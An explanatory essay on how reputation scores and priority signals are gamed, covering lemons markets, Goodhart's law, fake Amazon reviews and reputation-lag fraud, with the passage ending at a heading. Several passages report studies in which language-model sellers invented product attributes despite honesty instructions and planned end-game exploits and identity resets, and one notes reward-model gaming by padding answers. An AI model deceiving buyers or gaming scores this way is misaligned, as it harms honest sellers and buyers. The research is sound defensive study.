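# Gaming of reputation scores and priority signals: how manipulation makes honest signals unreliable, and how to design against it

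## What reputation scores and priority signals do, and why they are gamed

Reputation scores and priority signals are shared information that people, firms and software use to decide whom to deal with and who goes first. Online shops, freelance platforms, file-sharing networks, toll roads and markets run by AI agents rely on them. When some participants learn to raise their signals without earning it, everyone else's signals also become less useful, which hurts honest participants and the people they deal with.

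A buyer looking for a phone charger may find forty sellers offering what looks like the same one. She cannot test a charger before paying, so she goes by the sellers' star ratings, which are built from earlier buyers' reports. She ignores everyone below 4.8 and picks from the rest.

Drivers on the express lanes around San Francisco use a switch on their toll tag to declare whether the car holds 1, 2 or 3+ people. According to *FasTrak for Every Driver*, a guide for the region's motorists, solo drivers must choose 1 and pay the full toll, while carpools travel at a discount or free. The operator accepts the declaration and cannot easily look inside the car to check it. Utah's carpool lanes have the same problem. In KSL's *Is there really no enforcement of carpool lanes in Utah?*, from October 2026, a highway patrol officer acknowledged that passenger counts are hard to verify.

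The buyer can't see the charger's quality when deciding, and the operator can't see how many people are in the car, so both rely on a signal they can read at a glance. Many others rely on the same signal, so one rating sways thousands of buyers. The signal also benefits whoever holds it, through sales or through savings in tolls and time. This combination makes gaming attractive, because a seller who raises its rating once profits from every later buyer who looks at it.

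A *reputation score* is a public number that summarises a participant's past conduct and that others use to decide whether to deal with that participant. A *priority signal* is a claim or credential, such as "urgent" or "carpool", that gives its sender earlier or cheaper access to a shared resource. A *rater* is anyone whose report feeds into another participant's reputation score. An *honest participant* is one whose signal reflects its real conduct or need. A *manipulator* is a person or program that raises its own signal, or lowers someone else's, without the conduct or need that the signal stands for.

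In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru divide a reputation system into a formula that turns feedback into a score, a calculation that applies the formula, and a way to deliver the score to the people who need it. The formula can be as simple as adding 1 for each good report and subtracting 1 for each bad one. They judge a system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. A manipulator can make the scores less accurate by filing false reports, interfering with the calculation, or altering the result before it is delivered.

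### Costly signals and bare claims

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what happens when buyers have no useful signal at all. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang) and buyers do not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, reduces the argument to a product sold in two qualities. Suppose, for example, that a good car is worth $3,000 to a buyer and $2,500 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. Buyer and owner could both gain from the sale of any car. But a buyer who cannot tell good cars from lemons will pay at most their average value, which is $2,000 if half the cars are lemons. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only lemons remain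 on the market. With these numbers, good cars still sell as long as fewer than 25% of the cars are lemons, because the average then stays above $2,500.

In Akerlof's own, harsher example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to owners. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price. The harm from cheating therefore goes beyond the cheated buyer's loss because, as he put it, "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market".

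Ratings are meant to prevent this by sorting sellers, so that buyers don't have to treat every seller as average. Manipulation brings the problem back among sellers with the same rating. The five-star sellers who did not earn their rating are the lemons, and once buyers suspect there are many of them, they stop paying extra for five stars, even to sellers who earned them.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a signal can distinguish one type of sender from another. He used "signal" only for characteristics the sender can change, such as education, not fixed ones such as age. In his example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and he assumes that it teaches nothing useful. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone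 else.

A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than the plain wage of 1 whenever y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 as long as y* is below 2. So if the employer sets y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's belief about it is correct. If education cost both groups the same, either everyone would get it or nobody would, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

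The test of a signal, then, is whether it is harder or more expensive to send when it is false. An honest seller gets good ratings as a by-product of good service, while a cheat has to buy or invent them, so ratings can distinguish between sellers as long as false reports cost more than they bring in. A toll tag is closer to an unsupported claim, because a lone driver can set the switch to 3+ as easily as the driver of a full car can, and only the prospect of a fine discourages lying.

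On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for small jobs, workers apply with a short written proposal. Tailoring the proposal to the job was a signal that took time to produce until language models made it easy. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that a proposal one standard deviation better tailored used to improve a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. It stopped predicting that after language models came into wide use.

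In April 2023 the platform gave many workers a tool that writes cover letters for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Hardly anyone had cheated, but tailored letters had become easy for everybody to produce, and workers who still wrote their own lost the benefit of doing so.

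How much this harms able workers is harder to estimate. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before the tools, then simulated the extreme case in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the launch, though who gets the work could still have changed.

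The correlation between callbacks and the platform's own reputation score rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift by employers towards evidence that is harder to fake, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Employers may not have gained much from the shift, since in Galdin and Silbert's estimates from the earlier period, visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The shift also makes inflating the reputation score more rewarding.

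### Goodhart's law

The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point in 1975 about statistical regularities that policymakers try to use for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to group under the name.

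The simplest way a measure fails, called regressional, is through luck. If the measure is the true goal plus random error, choosing the highest score selects partly for error. A seller with three reviews, all five stars, will often outrank a better one with three hundred. In the extremal case, a measure that works over the ordinary range fails at very high values, where conditions differ. In the causal case, the person in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal by intervening, for instance by altering test scores, which doesn't improve learning.

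In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goals changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to measure. The usual example, which may be legend, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Fake reviews are another example, as is a lone driver setting a tag to 3+. Unlike luck, a manipulator responds to the rules. A platform can reduce the effect of luck on a rating by collecting more reviews, but a manipulator can order more reviews too.

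Pursuing a bad measure can be merely useless or do damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the useless case weak and the harmful case strong. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with harm more likely when the distribution has a long tail (rare but very large gaps). Manipulation plausibly produces such gaps. Most sellers' ratings may be close to what they deserve while a few are far too high, and a buyer who sorts by rating sees those few first.

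Some wrong scores result from noise rather than manipulation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate a marketplace where satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, so even a truthful seller draws complaints. Ordinary self-interest is not manipulation either. A seller may answer messages faster because buyers rate response speed, or a commuter may pick up a neighbour to use the carpool lane. Both act for the reward, and the system gets the conduct it wanted. Fraud is getting the reward without that conduct. Sabotage is lowering someone else's signal or stopping the system from working at all.

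Hoffman and colleagues sort attackers by motive. Selfish attackers manipulate scores for their own benefit, while malicious ones want to damage other people's reputations or disable the system. The two can overlap, since a seller who files false complaints against a rival may well be doing it for the money. Motive still affects which remedies work. A fraudster has reason to stop when fraud is no longer profitable, but someone who wants the system to fail does not. For that reason, Hoffman and colleagues consider attacks that disable the system difficult to defend against.

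### How an agent learns an exploit

An exploit is a repeatable way to change a signal without the conduct or need it is supposed to reflect. An agent, whether a person or a program, can come across one without knowing anything about how the score works, by trying different actions and repeating the ones that are rewarded. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple pricing algorithms learned to collude from their payoffs alone.

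The merchants in this experiment were language models that wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, they invented product attributes at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. They did so much less when lying lowered their rating and sales, but continued when lying carried no penalty. However, after each fall in its rating, a merchant also received a short note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. Without such a note, a language model may never connect a lost sale with its own invention. The experiment studied how models stop lying, but the same feedback could presumably teach them to lie, because an agent that tracks its sales closely will drift towards whatever sells, true or not.

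A more deliberate agent estimates the scoring rule by watching what changes the score. Freelancer.com, for example, sets the default order in which employers see applications using a formula based on the number and strength of each worker's past reviews, but it does not publish that formula. A worker who noted her position after every new review could estimate how far another would move her up, then arrange several tiny jobs with friends to get more reviews. Keeping the formula secret slows this but does not stop it, because anyone who can see the score can collect data on the rule.

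Scores that a machine has learned from examples can be gamed in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, gives the example of a score that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. An agent that discovers this can pad its answers to raise its score. The models in the study were too weak for such strategies, so the paper left this kind of gaming, known as adversarial Goodhart, out of its results. It suggests that later systems might be capable of it.

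By 2026 language models could find ways to game a system by reasoning from its rules, without practice. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated market in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both sellers and buyers. Each seller privately chose the quality of its goods, then advertised them as high or low quality at prices the platform fixed. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for high-quality goods and $1 for low-quality goods. Selling low-quality goods as high-quality earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers could respond only with a public thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

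No one had told the sellers to cheat, but when the researchers questioned them before they acted, every seller in all five runs planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% planned to drop a damaged identity and return under a new one, and 43% planned to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings appeared.

These are stated plans, and asking a model about an exploit may suggest it to the model, although Lei and colleagues also saw sellers actually re-enter and list counterfeits. The payoffs also favored lying by design. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would cheat in a real shop, but they are better evidence that a seller agent can identify weaknesses in a rating system before making any sales.

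Gaming a signal doesn't require any wish to harm. Spence observed half a century ago that a student who gets an education because it pays "need not think of himself as signaling". A pricing algorithm has no ill will toward customers, and a merchant agent instructed to maximise sales may fill in "waterproof" simply because listings with that word sell. A platform that acts only where it can prove bad intent will therefore miss much of the manipulation it has. It should look for gaps between the signal and the conduct, whatever their cause.

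Anyone who designs or audits such a signal faces a series of decisions, and their order matters. The designer first measures how much manipulation harms honest participants, because that determines how much protection is justified, and then lists the possible exploits and tests them. Next, the designer sets rules for who may hold an identity, how ratings are combined, how false claims are penalized, and who gets priority on what evidence. After launch, someone has to monitor the system, because participants keep learning.

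## Measuring the harm to honest participants

When cheats acquire a signal, it becomes weaker evidence about everyone who holds it. We can calculate how much weaker with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a site has 200 sellers, half of them good. Good sellers earn a top rating 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, so 90 good sellers and 10 bad ones have top ratings. A buyer who picks a top-rated seller at random gets a good one 90% of the time.

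Suppose 50 of the 100 bad sellers now buy top ratings. Five of the other 50 still get one by luck, so 55 bad sellers have top ratings, along with 90 good ones. The chance that a buyer who picks a top-rated seller gets a good one falls to 90 in 145, or 62%. If all 100 bad sellers buy top ratings, the chance is 90 in 190, or 47%. The buyer would do better to pick a seller at random, which gives 50%. She would do better still to pick one of the ten sellers without a top rating, because all of them are good.

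If a share m of the bad sellers cheats, the chance that a top-rated seller is good is 0.9 / (1 + 0.9m). The first cheats do the most damage: the chance drops from 90% to 83% when the first tenth of bad sellers cheat, but only from 50% to 47% when the last tenth join in. About two-thirds of the total drop has happened by the time half of the bad sellers cheat.

Lying makes claims of urgency unreliable more easily, because real urgency is rare. Suppose 100 drivers are waiting. The 10 who have urgent trips flag them, and 30 of the other 90 falsely do the same. Only a quarter of the flags are then true. Even if only 10 of the 90 lied, half of the flags would be false.

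The lies also make honest drivers wait longer. If flagged cars go first, in random order, an urgent car has an average of 4.5 cars ahead of it when nobody lies and 19.5 when 30 drivers do. For the 60 honest drivers who are in no hurry, the average rises from 54.5 to 69.5. The total number of places these two groups lose in the queue equals the total the liars gain.

### Misinformation and mistrust

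Who bears the harm depends on whether people know about the cheating. Suppose a good charger is worth $20 to a buyer and a bad one nothing, and buyers pay whatever they expect a charger to be worth. When a top rating means a 90% chance of a good seller, they pay $18. If half the bad sellers then cheat and buyers don't know, buyers still pay $18, but on average the chargers are now worth $12.41, so buyers lose $5.59 per purchase. This is the *misinformation effect*, the harm done when people believe a false signal. Honest sellers still get $18 a sale, but they make fewer sales because the top-rated group now includes 55 bad sellers instead of 10.

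Once buyers learn how common cheating is, they pay only $12.41. They no longer lose money on average, but an honest seller now gets $5.59 less for the same charger. This is the *mistrust effect*, the harm done when people discount all signals because some are false. It can outlast the cheating. If the site removes every bought rating and buyers don't notice, they keep paying $12.41 for chargers that are again worth $18 on average, and honest sellers lose the difference.

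Both effects occur on the road too. Drivers who make way for someone falsely claiming an emergency are victims of misinformation. If this leads them to stop making way for anyone, their mistrust delays the next driver who has a real emergency.

### Fake reviews on Amazon

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) estimated both effects for Amazon. An earlier draft (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) has the method details and the full simulation results.

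Sellers buy fake reviews in private Facebook groups. A recruit buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, which carries Amazon's "verified purchase" label because the purchase is real. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes with $5 to $10 extra. Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, counted 23 active groups in an average week, each with about 16,000 members and 568 posts by sellers per day.

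Research assistants watched these groups from October 2019 to June 2020 and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The team tracked the prices, ratings, reviews, search positions and sales ranks of those products and their close competitors on Amazon. Watching the groups gave unusually direct evidence of who cheated, since most studies have to guess from suspicious patterns in the reviews.

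The team had to infer which individual reviews were fake, so they labelled a reviewer as fake if that person had given five stars to several products that bought reviews. By this measure, fakes made up 47% of the average manipulator's five-star reviews and lifted its rating by 0.7 stars. Gandhi and colleagues define quality as the chance that a genuine reviewer gives five stars, and they estimate it at 41% for manipulators and 64% for honest products. If they mislabelled any happy customers as fake, these figures make the manipulators look worse than they are.

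A July 2023 survey measured mistrust by showing 401 people ten Amazon product pages each and asking how likely it was that each seller had bought reviews. An answer of x% paid x cents if the seller had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if not. The average answer was 42% for products that had bought reviews and 39% for those that had not, so respondents could hardly tell them apart. In a later survey, reading the reviews didn't help either (35.2% against 34.8%). People were most suspicious of high ratings. For products with few reviews, the average answer was about 31% for the lowest-rated and 49% for the highest-rated.

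The payment rule is flawed because it rewards extreme answers. Someone who puts the chance at 40% earns 52 cents on average by answering 40 but 60 cents by answering 0, so a respondent who cared only about money would always choose 0 or 100. The median answers were 40% and 36%, which suggests that most people did not work this out. But the survey probably measures the level of suspicion only roughly. When the researchers asked, without paying for accuracy, how many products in 100 had bought reviews, the average answer was 31. The true share in their data was 19%.

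Next they fitted a model of demand to weekly sales. Shoppers in the model weigh price, search position and expected quality, and may buy nothing. In its simplest form, the expected quality of a product with rating R is

s × c + (1 − s) × R

where s is how likely the shopper thinks it is that the seller bought reviews, and c is the quality she would expect if it did. Suppose a rating implies that 90% of customers are happy. A shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller bought reviews, and that a seller who did would really satisfy only 50%. She then expects 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74%. In the fitted model, a 1% rise in expected quality increases sales by about 1.5%.

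The formula separates the ratings from shoppers' beliefs about them, so the researchers could change one without the other. They simulated a market with fake reviews and trusting shoppers, one with suspicious shoppers but no fake reviews, and one with both fake reviews and suspicious shoppers, as on Amazon. They compared each with a market that had neither, and let sellers adjust their prices.

With both effects present, manipulators sold 27.2% more units and honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer, according to *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the 2025 version. In the 2024 draft, the figures were 25.4% and 4.1%. That draft also reported that the median manipulator charged $0.23 more and the median honest seller $0.06 less, for products that typically cost about $24.

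In the 2024 simulation, manipulators gained about 168,000 sales and honest sellers lost about 185,000. The honest sellers' loss is smaller in percentage terms (4.4%, compared with a 27.2% gain for manipulators) only because honest sellers have much more of the market.

The dollar totals in the 2024 draft give these changes, relative to a market with no fake reviews and no suspicion:

| Simulated market | Buyers' welfare | Honest sellers' profit | Manipulators' profit | Platform revenue |
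|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.8% | −3.2% | +30.2% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, suspicious shoppers | +0.15% | −1.7% | −3.5% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews, suspicious shoppers | −0.7% | −4.9% | +27.7% | −1.0% |

Misinformation does most of the harm to buyers because it sends them to products that are much worse than they expect. Mistrust also caused about 150,000 mistakes in the simulation, but they tended to be minor, such as choosing a slightly worse product. With prices held fixed, mistrust cost the average shopper only $0.01.

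Mistrust is more serious for honest sellers. A highly rated seller can normally charge more than lower-rated rivals. Suspicious shoppers see less difference between them, so the better seller has to compete on price. Most of what it loses goes to buyers. In the 2024 draft, the price cuts more than made up for buyers' mistakes, leaving the average shopper $0.03 better off. Gandhi and colleagues are a little more cautious in the 2025 version, where they say price competition "largely" offsets the harm to buyers.

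UCLA Anderson Review reports that mistrust hurts honest sellers more than fake reviews do. The 2024 results show the opposite, that misinformation reduced honest sellers' profit almost twice as much as mistrust did. The ranking may have changed between versions. In either case, measuring only the harm to buyers misses most of the effect of mistrust.

The benefit to buyers may not last. The simulations keep the same products on sale at the same quality, regardless of profits. In a real market, some honest sellers whose margins shrink will leave or stop spending money on quality, and newcomers with good products may not enter. This is Akerlof's lemons problem, and it would harm buyers as well as sellers.

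### An experiment with shoppers

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of misinformation directly. They had a representative sample of 10,000 people in the UK shop for headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners on a site resembling Amazon. Each person chose one of five products with the same price and had a chance of receiving it free. The consumer organisation Which? had rated one of the five a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the others mediocre, but participants did not see these ratings.

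With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose the "Don't Buy" product. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more. Obvious fakes, including some whose writers admitted being paid, worked about as well.

To value these mistakes, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full and accurate information about the products and asked what they would pay for them. They estimated that fake stars and text together lost buyers 12 cents per dollar spent. People who said they distrusted reviews lost 8 cents, and those who trusted them lost 13. Frequent online shoppers lost more than occasional ones, so experience doesn't seem to prevent the loss.

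The experiment's estimate of 12 cents per dollar is about twenty times what the Amazon simulation implies, which is roughly 0.6 cents when its total loss to buyers is divided by total sales. Much of the gap probably comes from the set-up. The experiment showed every shopper in the treated groups a bad product with fake reviews, ruled out buying nothing and kept all prices equal. In the simulation, manipulators made only about 16% of sales. The 12 cents better describes the harm to a shopper who sees a well-disguised bad product than the average harm across a marketplace.

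A warning at the top of the search page, with tips on spotting fakes, cut the loss by 44%. But warnings can have side effects once reviewers adapt. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that when more buyers are aware of fakes, fake reviewers write more moderate reviews, which are harder to tell from real ones. This benefits buyers who remain naive but gives less information to those who were already wary. Honest reviewers also understate the quality of very good products to avoid looking fake, so the best sellers may get lower ratings than they deserve.

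### Why quiet enforcement pays the platform so little

Amazon takes a percentage of sales, so its revenue rises when shoppers overestimate products and falls when they distrust ratings. In one scenario in the 2024 simulation, Amazon removes every fake review from the existing market without telling anyone, so shoppers lose the false signals that made them spend more but stay as suspicious as before. Amazon's revenue falls by 0.8%, honest sellers' profits rise by 3.3%, and buyers are 0.8% better off. Of the simulated options, this one is the best for buyers and the worst for Amazon.

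If shoppers also learn that the fakes are gone, platform revenue rises by 1.0% and honest sellers' profits by 5.2%. Platform revenue rises more, by 1.7%, if the platform leaves all the fakes in place and persuades shoppers that there are none. This would be hard to sustain, because disappointed customers would notice. The model therefore implies that a platform interested only in revenue should advertise strict enforcement and remove just enough fakes to make that claim believable.

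Amazon publicises its enforcement, and has announced legal action against 115 fake-review brokers in two years, for example. This publicity helps honest sellers if it reflects real removals, since mistrust fades only when buyers hear about the clean-up. But outsiders can't easily tell from the publicity alone whether it does.

The versions of the paper differ on whether fake reviews benefit Amazon overall. The text of the 2024 draft describes a slight gain in revenue, but its simulation totals show a loss of about 1%. Gandhi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Even so, a 1% gain from removing fake reviews may not cover the cost, and most of the benefit goes to honest sellers and buyers.

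### Could manipulation help buyers?

Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, proved that fake reviews make ratings more informative if better firms manipulate more than worse ones, and less informative if worse firms manipulate more. In the example with 200 sellers, if the ten good sellers without a top rating buy one and no bad seller does, the chance that a top-rated seller is good rises from 90% to 91%.

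Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, extended the argument to competing firms. They write a firm's rating as R = θ + F + ε, where θ is quality, F is manipulation and ε is luck. If manipulation is proportional to quality, so that F = kθ, the rating becomes (1 + k)θ + ε. When k is positive, better firms manipulate more, and ratings depend more on quality relative to luck. When k is negative, worse firms manipulate more, and the effect is reversed. If quality and luck have equal variance, quality explains 50% of the variation in ratings without manipulation, 69% when k is 0.5, and 20% when k is −0.5.

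Dellarocas also found that for better firms to manipulate more, a little extra manipulation has to add more to a good firm's profit than to a bad firm's, after subtracting its cost. (Profit is then *supermodular* in quality and manipulation.) This could happen if a few more stars are worth most to products near the top of the search results, or if satisfied customers come back.

On Amazon, the evidence suggests that fake reviews tend to promote poor products rather than help good ones get noticed. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulation has a large causal effect on sales. They also found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, particularly for young products, which have the strongest reason to need a few early reviews.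 If good products had been using fake reviews to get noticed, their ratings should have held up.

Fake reviews also cost less for products that are cheap to make, because a seller who buys a review gives away a unit of the product and pays Amazon's commission, tax and PayPal fees. Gandhi and Hollenbeck compare two products that both sell for $25. If the worse one costs $15 to make and the better one costs $20, the worse one needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review and the better one needs 8.1. Good products also have less to gain, because they already have more and better genuine reviews. In simulations by Gandhi and colleagues, most manipulators recovered the cost of a first fake review within a few quarters, while only about half of honest products would have done so after two years.

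Paid reviews can attract good sellers if the payment is the same for good and bad reviews. Gandhi and colleagues cite research on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, where better sellers chose to join an incentivised review scheme and the market worked better as a result. Sellers who buy fake reviews on Amazon, by contrast, pay only for five stars.

The harm also depends on how well buyers understand the manipulation. In Yasui and Yoshimoto's model, buyers who know how firms manipulate can correct for it and benefit from the extra information. If buyers are naive, they lose, and tougher competition can lead to more manipulation. The shoppers in the Amazon survey fall in between, since they know fakes are common but can't tell which products have them.

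Manipulation can be a waste even where it improves ratings. Dellarocas found that if honest opinions are precise enough, every firm and society would be better off if nobody could manipulate. Each firm still has to manipulate, because buyers who expect inflated ratings will discount even honest ones. An honest seller then has to choose between paying for fake ratings and looking worse than it is.

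### What an auditor should track

The most useful number is the share of top-rated participants who deserve their rating. The average rating doesn't measure this, because fake ratings raise the average. An auditor can estimate the share by buying from a random sample of top-rated sellers and testing the goods. If the auditor also tests a random sample of lower-rated sellers and knows how many sellers are at each level, they can estimate how often good and bad sellers get top ratings, which are the rates used in Bayes' rule.

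Priority signals can be roughly checked without testing individual drivers. If hospital records or roadside counts suggest that about 10% of cars are urgent and 40% are flagged, at most a quarter of the flags can be true.

The auditor should record how many participants manipulate, how much this changes their scores, and whether they are better or worse than the rest. If the better sellers manipulate more, Dellarocas's argument may apply, and removing fakes could make ratings less informative. If the worse sellers do, as on Amazon, every fake removed should help. The auditor should also check the signal in the form people see. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* reports that AI-written summaries are more positive, relative to the average rating, for products with more fake reviews. A site could therefore have fairly accurate star ratings and still mislead people who read only the summary.

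The operator needs to measure users' beliefs separately. It can regularly survey users on what share of participants they think cheat, and test whether they can pick out the cheats in real examples. If fakes become rarer but suspicion doesn't fall, mistrust still harms honest participants and the operator needs to make its enforcement more visible. If suspicion falls while fakes remain common, users are becoming easier to deceive.

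Finally, the auditor should track honest participants' sales, prices and profits (or, on a road, their waiting times) and compare them with those of similar participants who face little manipulation. Sales alone can understate the harm, because an honest seller may keep its customers only by cutting its price. The platform's revenue is an even worse measure. In the 2024 simulation, revenue was only 1% lower than in a market with no fake reviews or suspicion, while honest sellers lost almost 5% of their profits.

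## Listing the ways a score can be exploited, and testing them

Once a designer knows how much manipulation hurts honest participants, they need to work out how someone would do it. Hoffman and colleagues group attacks by what they achieve: raising the attacker's own score, lowering someone else's, escaping a bad record, or stopping the system from working. Grouping them by the part of the system they exploit is more useful to someone who has to fix it. A score depends on the reports that go into it, how soon they arrive, how much each one counts, and which identity they are attached to. All four have weak points, and the payoff determines whether anyone will exploit them.

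### False praise and false complaints

The *manipulation cost* of a score is what a manipulator must spend to move it past the level at which others change their behaviour. This cost rises with the number of ratings already there. Suppose buyers ignore anyone below 4.8 stars, and a seller has 20 ratings averaging 4.3. The seller needs 50 false five-star ratings to reach 4.8, but would need 500 if it had 200 ratings with the same average. At $20 per false rating, the manipulation cost is $1,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

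Near the top of the scale, it takes far fewer false ratings to lower a score than to raise it, because the score has more room to fall. A rival with 200 ratings averaging 4.9 drops below 4.8 after six one-star ratings. If the rival has only 20 ratings with the same average, one is enough. Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a single malicious reviewer in *Hijacking online reviews* and also found that the damage is greatest when honest reviews are scarce. People in their model choose what to rate partly by its current average, so an early false complaint can drive away people whose ratings would have corrected that average.

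When a seller files a false complaint against a competitor, its gain depends on how many of the competitor's lost customers it picks up. With forty similar sellers in the market, it can expect about one in 39 of those customers, but with only two, it gets them all. False complaints should therefore be more of a problem in small markets.

A site could stop false complaints by counting only praise, but then honest buyers could not warn each other. A compromise is to make the score less sensitive to complaints. Hoffman and colleagues point out that this protects honest sellers from groups of liars but lets dishonest sellers keep cheating for longer.

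### Cheating before the news arrives

Reputation deters cheating by putting future sales at risk. Suppose a seller makes $25 profit on each $100 sale. If she takes the money and sends nothing, she keeps all $100, so cheating earns her an extra $75, which is the profit on three honest sales. She has a reason to stay honest if she would lose more than three later sales because of a bad rating.

But buyers don't know they have been cheated until the parcel fails to arrive, a delay called *reputation lag*. If the delay is 14 days and she makes one sale a day, she can cheat 14 buyers before the first complaint appears. That earns her an extra $1,050, so bad ratings would now deter her only if they lost her more than 42 later sales. In *exit fraud*, a seller builds a good reputation and then cheats shortly before leaving. She has no later sales to lose, so bad ratings can't deter her.

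*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) models an attacker facing 400 users who share news of his conduct through a social network. Users refuse to deal with him once they know of at least five more cheats than good deals. An attacker who only cheats could do so five times in total if news reached everyone instantly, or 2,000 times (five per user) if it never spread. In the simulations, a slow attacker managed little more than five cheats and a very fast one came close to 2,000. The midpoint came when the attacker acted about as often as all the users together exchanged news.

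Mixing good deals in with the cheating hardly helped, because each good deal allowed the attacker only about one more cheat. He did far better by doing all the good deals first, waiting for the news to spread, and then cheating. Once all 400 users have heard about a good deal, each of them will tolerate one more cheat. With 64 good deals, the maximum number of cheats rises from 400 × 5 = 2,000 to 400 × (64 + 5) = 27,600, and a fast enough attacker who waited long enough came close to it.

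This makes reputation lag most useful to someone who plans to leave. Sirur and Muller suggest spreading news faster or limiting how quickly anyone can make deals. They warn that their results may not apply directly to sites such as eBay, where one company collects and displays all the ratings. But delivery times still cause a lag there, so capping the number of sales awaiting confirmation would limit how much a seller could steal before the first complaint.

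There is some evidence of exit fraud on eBay. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied sellers' feedback histories and found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving the site than their lifetime average. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave. Exit fraud would produce this pattern, but so would a seller who fell ill, shipped orders late and then closed the shop.

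In the same study, sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% before their first complaint and shrinking by 8% after it. The next complaints arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. An earlier version of the study explains the faster complaints with a model in which sellers make less effort once their reputation has fallen, because they have less left to protect. A very harsh penalty for a first complaint could therefore encourage the conduct it is meant to prevent.

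The AI sellers studied by Lei and colleagues had planned to exploit the end of the game. They seldom reasoned about deception in the early rounds but reasoned about it much more often in rounds 8 to 10.

### Many small honest sales, one large fraud

Suppose a seller completes 50 honest sales of $2 each, then takes $500 for a camera and never sends it. Fifty of his 51 ratings are positive, so his score is still 98%. At a 25% profit margin, he also earned $25 from the small sales that built his record.

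This attack, called *value imbalance*, works because a $2 sale counts as much as a $500 one. Only $100 of the seller's $600 in sales was honest, so his score falls to 17% if the site weights ratings by the value of the sale. To steal $500 and still show 98%, he would first need $24,500 of honest sales, for instance 49 cameras. Those would earn him about $6,000 in profit, so stealing would put a profitable business at risk.

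Weighting ratings by sale value leaves buyers of cheap items exposed. After honestly selling 49 cameras at $500 each, a seller could take $2 from each of 250 people, send them nothing, and still have a 98% score. Weighting also makes a single large fake sale useful. If the seller "sells" a $500 camera to a friend and quietly returns the money, the friend's rating counts as much as 250 honest $2 sales. With a 10% commission, this costs the seller $50. A false complaint about an expensive order also does more damage.

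Showing both scores would help. The camera fraud leaves the seller with 98% by number of sales but 17% by value, while cheating the 250 small buyers leaves him with 98% by value but 16% by number. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) generalizes this into a design rule that signals should be chosen so that inflating one exposes the attacker on another. Showing both scores doesn't stop the fake camera sale, however, because it raises both.

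A score can also give credit for the wrong kind of conduct. The earlier version of the eBay study describes "buying a reputation", in which sellers collect good feedback through purchases rather than sales. Paying promptly for postcards is weak evidence that someone will ship a camera they have sold.

### Starting again under a new name

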